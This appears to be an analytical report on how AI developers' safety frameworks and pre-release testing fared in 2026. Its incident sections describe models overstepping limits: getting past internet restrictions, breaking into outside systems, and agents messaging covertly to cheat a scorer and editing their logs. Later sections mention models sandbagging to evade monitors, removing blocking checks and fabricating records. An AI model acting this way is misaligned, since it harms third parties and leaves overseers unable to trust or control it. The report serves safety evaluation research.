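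Companies also change important practices without waiting to revise their frameworks. By August 2026, while still rewriting its framework, OpenAI had strengthened monitoring throughout development and begun adding alignment and security safeguards earlier. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The changes followed the Hugging Face breach, but according to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI said they were not solely a response to it and that it was raising its standards as its models improved.

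On 30 November Amodei announced in a blog post that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). In the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait could affect Anthropic's AI development more than most of the changes in versions 3.1 to 3.4, but a count of versions would not include it.

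### Flexibility and commitment

A framework that leaves details to staff can adapt quickly, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In the current version, Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

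The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the revised policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He argues that Anthropic can change it at any time, so readers ultimately have to trust the company. He also says the rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending the change, answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts, however, that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

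The warning doesn't fully answer the complaint, because people expect a company to try to keep a promise even if it has an escape clause. The company still has a duty to be open about changes. Anthropic promises to publish every new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. Outsiders can then see that a threshold has moved and ask whether the company moved it because the old one was badly worded or because a model was about to cross it.

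### Annual reviews required by law

Some developers must now review their safety frameworks on a schedule. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to review theirs at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, as published the same year, assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate.

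With six new categories a year, an annual revision would leave an average backlog of three. Requiring at least one revision a year would not have made Google DeepMind revise more often, because all of its intervals were already shorter than a year. OpenAI's 484-day interval would have exceeded that limit.

However, the requirement may not apply to the documents compared here. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that meets the Californian law and publicly summarises its framework under the European code. When OpenAI (2026) published that document on 28 May 2026, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy. A company could therefore review its legal document every year and leave the thresholds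 in its voluntary one unchanged for longer.

An annual review doesn't always lead to a revision. A company can conclude that its framework is still adequate and leave every category as it was. That conclusion is reliable only if the reviewers know about any dangers the framework omits.

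## What the tests of 2026 missed and what they caught

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that several of their models had gone beyond their instructions during internal use or testing, and that some had broken into other organisations' systems. The first case fits well with the claim that tests lag behind new attacks because developers can test only for what someone has thought of, but the others resulted more from weak isolation, missing monitoring and a wrong setting.

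### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. In May the company had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When staff used it under monitoring, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's "existing deployment evaluations had not captured".

One example came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when restrictions kept them off the internet, but this one spent an hour getting past them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the new training method and used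 it in their own entries.

OpenAI suggests that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss this kind of behaviour. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance at each step of trying to get around an obstacle. It would try at least once in about 2% of 20-step tests and about 86% of 2,000-step jobs. A long job can also go wrong even though each step looks acceptable, so a monitor that approves or blocks single actions may let through a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole.

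OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long jobs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session. It then checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. A replay is an imperfect check, because the model may not behave the same way twice. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

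### The Hugging Face intrusion

A day later OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The models had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI was evaluating their capabilities, so it wasn't testing whether they would stay within the exercise.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate found a way to leave each other messages, then worked together to look for ways to cheat.

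Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation but could redact non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

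They think the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had changed some entries to show a different action from the one they took. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automatic scorer rather than people. But testers use these records to decide what a model did, so they can't fully trust a record even if it looks clean.

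Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had earlier warnings. The first known message between agents dates from 12 May, during training. In late May one of OpenAI's teams noticed message activity and unauthorised internet access. On 5 July the security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. Testing resumed, and agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion on 20 July, 69 days after the first known message.

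OpenAI already had systems that monitor models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the incident itself helped OpenAI get better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests for similar cases. It found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. When it published its findings, it had reached two organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

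In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, had left the connection open.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real but continued anyway, reaching a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison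 of models.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a sample of 3,000 would have had a 12% chance of including at least one of the six. The real chance was probably lower, since four of the six came from a single scenario. Many of the other runs may have had no working connection, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can.

### Sorting the causes

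Testing can miss a failure because nobody has written a test for it, because the test is too unlike real use, or because testers set up the environment wrongly. Most of these cases involve more than one cause, but the main cause differs from case to case.

| Case | First known sign | When the developer recognised it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | By mid-May | During internal use; date not published | No test covered the behaviour |
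| Hugging Face intrusion | 12 May | 20 July | Weak isolation and no monitoring of the test |
| Intrusions by Claude models | April | 24 July | Internet access left on by mistake |

The long-running model is the clearest support for the claim that tests are limited by what developers know. OpenAI ran its tests, but they didn't cover what the model did once it could keep working for long enough. Unrealistic tests are also part of the explanation, because OpenAI could have known that the model would work for much longer than the tests lasted, even if it couldn't have predicted what the model would do in that time.

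The intrusions by Claude models support the claim least. Anthropic was testing the models because it knew they could hack. Checking the connection before the test or monitoring the test live could have revealed the mistake, and neither requires anticipating a new danger. Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented the intrusions.

The Hugging Face case falls between these two. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI describes dedicated tests for unauthorised coordination only after the incident. But a team had seen the agents' messages six weeks before the attack and didn't pass this on. Sharing that information would have helped more than adding more tests.

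This test also differed from real use because it lacked safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which models attack the infrastructure around an ExploitGym test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A result without them could greatly overstate the danger from the released product, but it is the relevant result for anyone running the same unprotected model inside the company.

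We can't tell from these cases how common each cause is, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to investigate and disclose them. Anthropic found its incidents only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look for them.

### Why a check at release comes too late

Eighteen months earlier, METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies relied too heavily on tests just before release. Such tests make sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can endanger other people as soon as it exists. Before a pre-release test took place, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could pursue a harmful goal while the company was using or training it.

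METR still considers pre-deployment testing necessary because it can prevent customers from causing harm. It recommends that companies also forecast what their next models will be able to do, and test for dangerous capabilities at least before staff begin to use a model widely. It also wants better internal security and monitoring, and more openness about unreleased models.

The events of 2026 support the central argument, though mainly for the third danger. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to the models in either of OpenAI's July cases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

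But the same events complicate METR's advice to test earlier. The intrusions at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's review happened during capability tests, so running those tests earlier would only have created the danger sooner. A company that tests earlier also needs to isolate and monitor its tests as if they could cause harm themselves. Anthropic similarly concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standards as any other system its models run in.

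The law does little to fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but Transformer notes that the law sets no minimum standard for what they do. Developers report on these risks to a state office, and the reports don't have to be public. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in the article, thinks the Hugging Face intrusion would not have counted as a reportable incident. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the GitHub episode at least ten weeks after it happened.

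### From unauthorised coordination to a test

The coordination between OpenAI's agents shows how quickly a failure can become a test. When OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the card already had a section on unintended communication between agents. OpenAI says this work draws on what it observed in the Hugging Face incident.

The section appeared 45 days after OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion and 100 days after 26 May, when agents first gained unintended internet access. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in 45 days and about 1.8 in 100. Building tests faster would have shortened only the 45-day delay. To shorten the 100-day delay, OpenAI would have had to recognise the importance of what its staff saw in May.

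In one of the new tests, an agent finds a simulated message board where posts encourage it to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI also searched the models' reasoning during hard ExploitGym tasks. Sol speculated about other agents and whether it could contact them in 43% of sampled runs, compared with under 4% for Astra.

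These are large improvements on a failure much like the one in July. They are weaker evidence about other ways agents might work together. OpenAI acknowledges that when Astra came out, its tests didn't measure whether an agent contacts other agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, although the company had already noticed this behaviour internally.

By December, the system cards for OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6.2, included a test for "unauthorized coordination", which OpenAI defines as agents carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. That covers one part of what happened in July, when agents also sought each other out and divided up the work. OpenAI says it often turns known failures into tests, but it doesn't attribute this one to the Hugging Face incident.

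### What the tests caught

The clearest success was the Critical cybersecurity finding for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed it two days before beginning to release the model, but had already acted on the preliminary results in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model's hacking abilities before release.

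The result also changed how OpenAI's own staff could use Astra. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored all work in which Astra used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Some of these controls followed from the Hugging Face incident, but the company had to strengthen them once it knew that Astra might be at the Critical level.

This test had several advantages over the ones that failed. OpenAI's framework already covered the danger, testers could measure hacking ability, and the preliminary result arrived while there was still time to act. A good test for a known danger can therefore keep up with a fast-improving model. This is some evidence that testing before release isn't hopeless.

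Alignment tests also appear to have stopped a release. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. We know less about these tests than about the Critical finding, but the shelved release is the stronger example of a test affecting a decision, because the Critical rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

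Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra had given mixed results on the same weakness. One test, taken alone, suggested that the problem had been solved. OpenAI built it after the Hugging Face incident, placing decoy systems near very hard hacking tasks and checking whether models would attack the decoys. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, while Astra made none.

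The UK's AI Security Institute then put Astra through simulated hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This supports Anthropic's suggestion that clearer instructions would have helped in its own incidents. The results are also a reason for caution about the zero in OpenAI's test, which covered two kinds of decoy and no targets on the wider internet.

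Even the 12% is hard to interpret, because Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. It may have attacked only because it judged that the targets weren't real. But Mythos 5 had judged real systems to be simulated, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated could still attack real ones.

OpenAI published *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it found that both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted what they refuse. Testing led OpenAI to rate GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model at that level it has released publicly. On most alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. thezvi thinks this means OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the dangers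 to grow as models improve. He may be right, but the scores would also be similar if the models' alignment hadn't changed.

The tests also revealed a weakness in the monitoring that OpenAI hopes will catch the next incident. When told to evade monitors, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and OpenAI found that its reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The estimate that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning before the Hugging Face breach comes from earlier models, whose reasoning was easier to read. OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, and it extended the monitoring to customers' use. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this monitoring in some tests.

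## Testing for failures nobody has listed

The tests that worked best in 2026 looked for dangers someone had already described. To find failures nobody has described, developers need situations they didn't think up themselves, which they can get from past conversations, other AI models or incidents.

### Replaying real conversations

Suppose the school is about to replace its AI maths tutor with a new version. The teachers could take last term's chats, cut each one off after a pupil's message, and have the new tutor write the next reply. They could look through the replies for anything odd, without deciding beforehand what counts as odd.

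*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Researchers pick messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, and have an unreleased model write the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind they want to track, the researchers write instructions for another model, which grades every response. The share it flags is their forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur after release. Once the model is released, they apply the same grader to real traffic to check the forecast.

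The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tools. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding tool and chats with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to ordinary chats.

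The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that when the frequency of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Standard tests, which used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were correct 54% of the time.

Those percentages come from only 13 cases. The simulation got 12 right and the standard tests got seven. Three of the standard tests' six misses were on extremism, where the tests had found no failures in either the old or the new model and so couldn't predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation still does better, with nine out of ten right against seven, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

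The strictest trial used GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers couldn't have fitted their predictions to the results, although they didn't make the final ones entirely in advance.

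Overall, these forecasts did no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. They were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

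### The unlisted behaviour it would have caught

GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which no earlier model in the study had done. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and had no category for it when the model came out. The researchers later found the behaviour by running their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so the audit would probably have caught it before release.

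This is one success, with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers describe it as limited evidence. Their worst forecast was for the same behaviour. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show it 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

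An audit of about 700,000 responses from real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. The auditors assumed they would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of responses would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and would appear fewer than ten times only about 0.5% of the time. If there were as many as ten unknown behaviours at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

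So any new behaviour was probably rarer than about 0.003%, if the audit was as sensitive as they assumed. In a product with 10 million daily requests, a behaviour just under that limit could still happen almost 300 times a day.

### Rare failures, attackers and tools

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, and testers replay 500,000 risky ones and find ten failures. If failures happen only in risky conversations, the overall rate is 1% of 10/500,000, or one in five million. A random sample of a million conversations would probably have contained none. But the method only works if the testers already know which conversations are risky.

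Attacks are harder to test this way. Past conversations contain some, but people designed them for the old model and its safeguards. The simulation also replaces only one response, while a real attacker reads the new model's reply and tries something else. Ordinary users may also ask for different things once a model can do more.

Tools create a different problem. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the new model may not make the same calls as the old one. Running the new model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

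They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one, and it had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. However, the judge used GPT-5.4, and a more capable model may detect differences that it missed.

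A company with less at stake can leave some real tools out of its tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents with simulated conversations. The bank can run 100 of them in under ten minutes, and they have caught faulty tool calls before any reached customers. But it replaces any tool that could change something with a stand-in, so the tests don't show what the agent's actions would have done to an account.

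Outside auditors with no access to OpenAI's records can run a weaker but still useful version of its method. OpenAI's researchers tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

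*Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each request will produce a bad answer, whereas an ordinary test only records whether it did. That probability can be far too small for a bad answer to show up in a single try. It can still be estimated because a language model assigns a probability to every output it could produce.

They then look at how the failure rate of the worst request rises as the sample grows. Suppose the worst of ten requests fails once in 100 million tries, the worst of 100 once in a million, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will fail about once in 100 tries. Testers who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failures. The pattern has to level off eventually because a probability can't exceed one, so the real method extrapolates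 more carefully.

The researchers report forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested, which would help a developer going from a small trial to a public launch. But testers have to name a behaviour before they can estimate its probability. The method therefore finds unlisted requests that trigger a listed failure, and would not have discovered calculator hacking. Like the rule of three, it also assumes that later requests resemble the ones in the sample.

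### Adversarial auditing by AI agents

Past conversations contain only situations that people have already been in. OpenAI also uses AI agents to invent new situations. An auditor agent gives the tested model a task, observes what it does, then changes the task or its surroundings and tries again. When testing the school's tutor, an auditor might see it mark forty papers honestly, then damage one of the files, then shorten the deadline, until the tutor invents a mark for a paper it couldn't open.

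OpenAI reports that its auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing checks that blocked their progress. Some models tried to get out of their restricted environment to recover lost data. Others made up replacement records and didn't tell the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the existing tests, staff confirm the finding and turn it into a fixed test for comparing later models. They can also check whether their safeguards would have detected and contained the failure.

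An audit can show that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs. If the auditor tries 5,000 versions of the marking task and the tutor invents a mark in one of them, the school can't conclude that this happens once in every 5,000 tasks. The auditor chose its versions to cause trouble, and real teachers might create that situation every week or never. The school would have to check its records to see how often files are damaged shortly before a deadline.

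### Whether testers can improve with the models

Auditors have a big advantage over a fixed set of tests because they improve when the models do. If a developer always audits a new model with one that is two months older, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the new model's horizon will stay at about 1.4 times the auditor's. A fixed test written for the older model would fall further behind with every release, and that growing gap would be much harder to manage than a constant one. The horizon is only a rough stand-in for skill at auditing, however.

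OpenAI uses the same idea to test its own containment. It assigns teams of its strongest models to continuously try to reach the internet from its research systems, escape their restrictions, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

However, better automated attackers may still miss failures that nobody has listed. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automated attackers beat human ones on standard benchmarks, but argues that they only search for the harms the benchmark's designers chose. He compares this with cryptography, where academics judged systems by their mathematics for about twenty years. Then a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, setup mistakes and weaknesses in human procedures. Researchers from other backgrounds also discovered that a device can leak its key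 through the time or power it uses, which decades of improvement in automated code-breaking had not revealed.

The argument applies less well to OpenAI's auditors than to the benchmark attackers Gaikwad has in mind. The auditors can change the whole environment, which gives them more chances to find unexpected behaviour. But a person or a model still has to recognise that behaviour as a failure. An auditor that isn't checking for breaches of pupils' privacy could see the tutor read out a classmate's marks and record the answer as helpful.

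Models have also shown little sign yet of being good at deciding what to test, as METR found when it asked them to design evaluations. And if an automated auditor and the model it tests learned from similar data, they may have the same blind spots. I expect automated auditors to keep up fairly well with new versions of known harms, and much less well with harms nobody has recognised.

### Tests built from incidents

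Real use reveals failures that neither people nor auditors would easily invent. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. Few testers would have thought of that failure, but writing a test for it is easy once it has happened.

OpenAI did this on a larger scale with the failures of its long-running model, and tried to match the tests to the kind and length of jobs the model did in practice. OpenAI says that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, a link that most safety tests lack. But the company changed the model's training and monitoring at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tests.

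A developer that trains a model on past incidents may teach it to avoid only those incidents. The developer could check for this by keeping some incidents out of training and seeing whether the model improves on those too. Training on incidents also requires one to happen first, which is a major drawback if the incident is serious.

### A filter that retrains itself

Developers who rely on patching follow much the same reasoning. They release a product, watch for failures and fix them quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes an unusually fast version from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor's staff used to update its filter, a small classifier, by hand. Each new threat took them from a few days to a couple of weeks, and they could handle three or four a month.

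The new system searches live traffic for unfamiliar jailbreaks and for harmful subjects missing from the filter's training data. To find those subjects, it measures how far each conversation is in meaning from the ten most similar training examples. It groups the most distant conversations, and when a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless trend or noise. Staff mostly find new jailbreaks themselves, through customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums.

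Once staff confirm a threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples. Half are harmless, because a filter trained only on harmful questions about gambling, for example, might learn to block the whole subject. The system then checks the examples and gives more weight to the kind of mistake the current filter makes, because a filter that tends to miss the threat needs different examples from one that blocks too much. Finally, it retrains and tests the filter, then either releases it or tries again.

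The filter went from version 0 to version 6 in this way, against three jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects.

| | Manual process | Self-updating system |
|---|---|---|
| Time per threat | A few days to two weeks | 16–24 hours |
| Work per threat | 40–90 hours | About 2 hours of staff time |
| Threats handled | 3–4 a month | 14 of 15 in two months |

Ming and colleagues report that the updated filter beat fixed filters up to five times its size on the six threats and kept its general ability to screen conversations. People had to take over for the one remaining threat of the 15.

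Sangfor handled fifteen threats in two months, or about 7.5 a month. At its old rate of three or four a month, its backlog would have grown by about four every month. With the new system, each threat waits roughly a day. The company may have taken on more threats because the new system let it, so the old backlog might not have grown that much, but the change in speed is large.

The 16 to 24 hours probably don't include the time before anyone notices the threat, because a round begins only after staff confirm it and collect at least 30 examples. Waiting for 30 examples is reasonable for gambling, which many people ask about, but a single careful attacker seeking help with a weapon would never produce a group of 30 conversations.

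### Whether patching absorbs the gap

If developers can fix new failures within a day, missing them in tests before release may not matter much. Gaikwad calls this the strongest argument against his position and partly accepts it. In late 2023, other researchers got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by using languages other than English. Gaikwad found much lower rates in a later model and thinks this is consistent with developers having learned from incidents. The two studies used different models and methods, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure how much patching helped.

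In his own experiment, he gave 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the other five languages, or 9.3%. Those 375 non-English requests are the same 75 translated five times, so they are not independent trials. But even Tagalog, the non-English language with the fewest failures, had five in 75, and a difference that large from English would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

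The experiment has other weaknesses. A machine translated the requests, another small model judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. The EPFL tests of AI agents, by contrast, found very similar results across seven languages. The gap between languages seems real in this model but may not hold for others.

More importantly, Gaikwad argues that a developer can fix only the failures it learns about, which depends on who reports them, in what language and to whom. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news. A faster repair process therefore helps most with harms that were already easy to report.

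Sangfor's filter is a partial answer, because it searches for unfamiliar subjects without needing a complaint first. But it covers only Sangfor's customers' traffic, and staff still decide what counts as harmful. One of its three new subjects was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which a company in another country might define quite differently or leave out.

Gaikwad wants more evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers'. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations partly meet this aim. The company wants them to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", ITPro reports. But all four specialise in AI research, so they may share many of OpenAI's assumptions about where to look for failures.

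The four outside assessors also have less access than some researchers expected. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks outsiders find blind spots by talking to employees. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

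### Harms and models that developers can't take back

Patching fixes a failure only after it has happened at least once. If an AI tutor gives away a solution, the school can fix it that evening and little is lost. But if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, a fix the next day doesn't undo the release. Patching therefore suits frequent, mild failures much better than failures that can do irreversible harm the first time.

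Patching also requires the developer to control the model. Anthropic or OpenAI can change a filter on its own servers, but once a model's weights are public, people can run the old copy without any filter. A company that hosts an open model can still add a filter, but that doesn't protect anyone from copies run elsewhere. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has more reason to test thoroughly beforehand, and should also test the model with the kinds of changes users could make to it.

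OpenAI hopes its auditors will help find failures that are too dangerous to wait for but can still appear in an isolated environment. For failures that neither audits nor replays reveal, the developer can only limit what the model can access or delay its release further.

### Waiting for better evidence

Holding a model back helps only if the developer uses the time to learn something. OpenAI has begun to organise this work around safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". An ordinary test lets a model go ahead unless someone finds a problem, whereas a safety case holds it back until the developer has argued convincingly that the risk is acceptable. A good argument has to include reasons to think that the list of dangers is long enough, so the developer becomes responsible for explaining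 any gaps.

OpenAI presents this as a goal. It acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that the company now prepares safety cases before certain training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says that evaluations and monitoring are costly but that going more slowly is worth it.

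On 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "slow the pace of model releases", but give it more confidence to proceed. Its pauses that year give an idea of how long such delays can be. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes it as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past network restrictions on 20 September.

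If the time horizon doubles every four months, a company that made no progress for 11 days would end up with a horizon about 6% shorter than it would have had, and two weeks without progress would make it about 8% shorter. The actual loss is probably smaller, since staff can work on other things in the meantime, though a competitor might use those days to release first.

How much testers can learn by delaying a release depends on the danger they are testing for. Eleven days is about enough for METR to measure a time horizon and ample time for Sangfor to retrain a filter. It is far too short to repeat the laboratory trial with novices, whose results took almost eight months. A company that waited for that kind of evidence before every release would fall far behind its rivals. Delaying a release also does not reduce the danger from a model that staff are already using.

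According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI said on about 1 December that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it had accepted without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It proposes a common standard under which every developer would prove it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first such level, the proof would mainly concern whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

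The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
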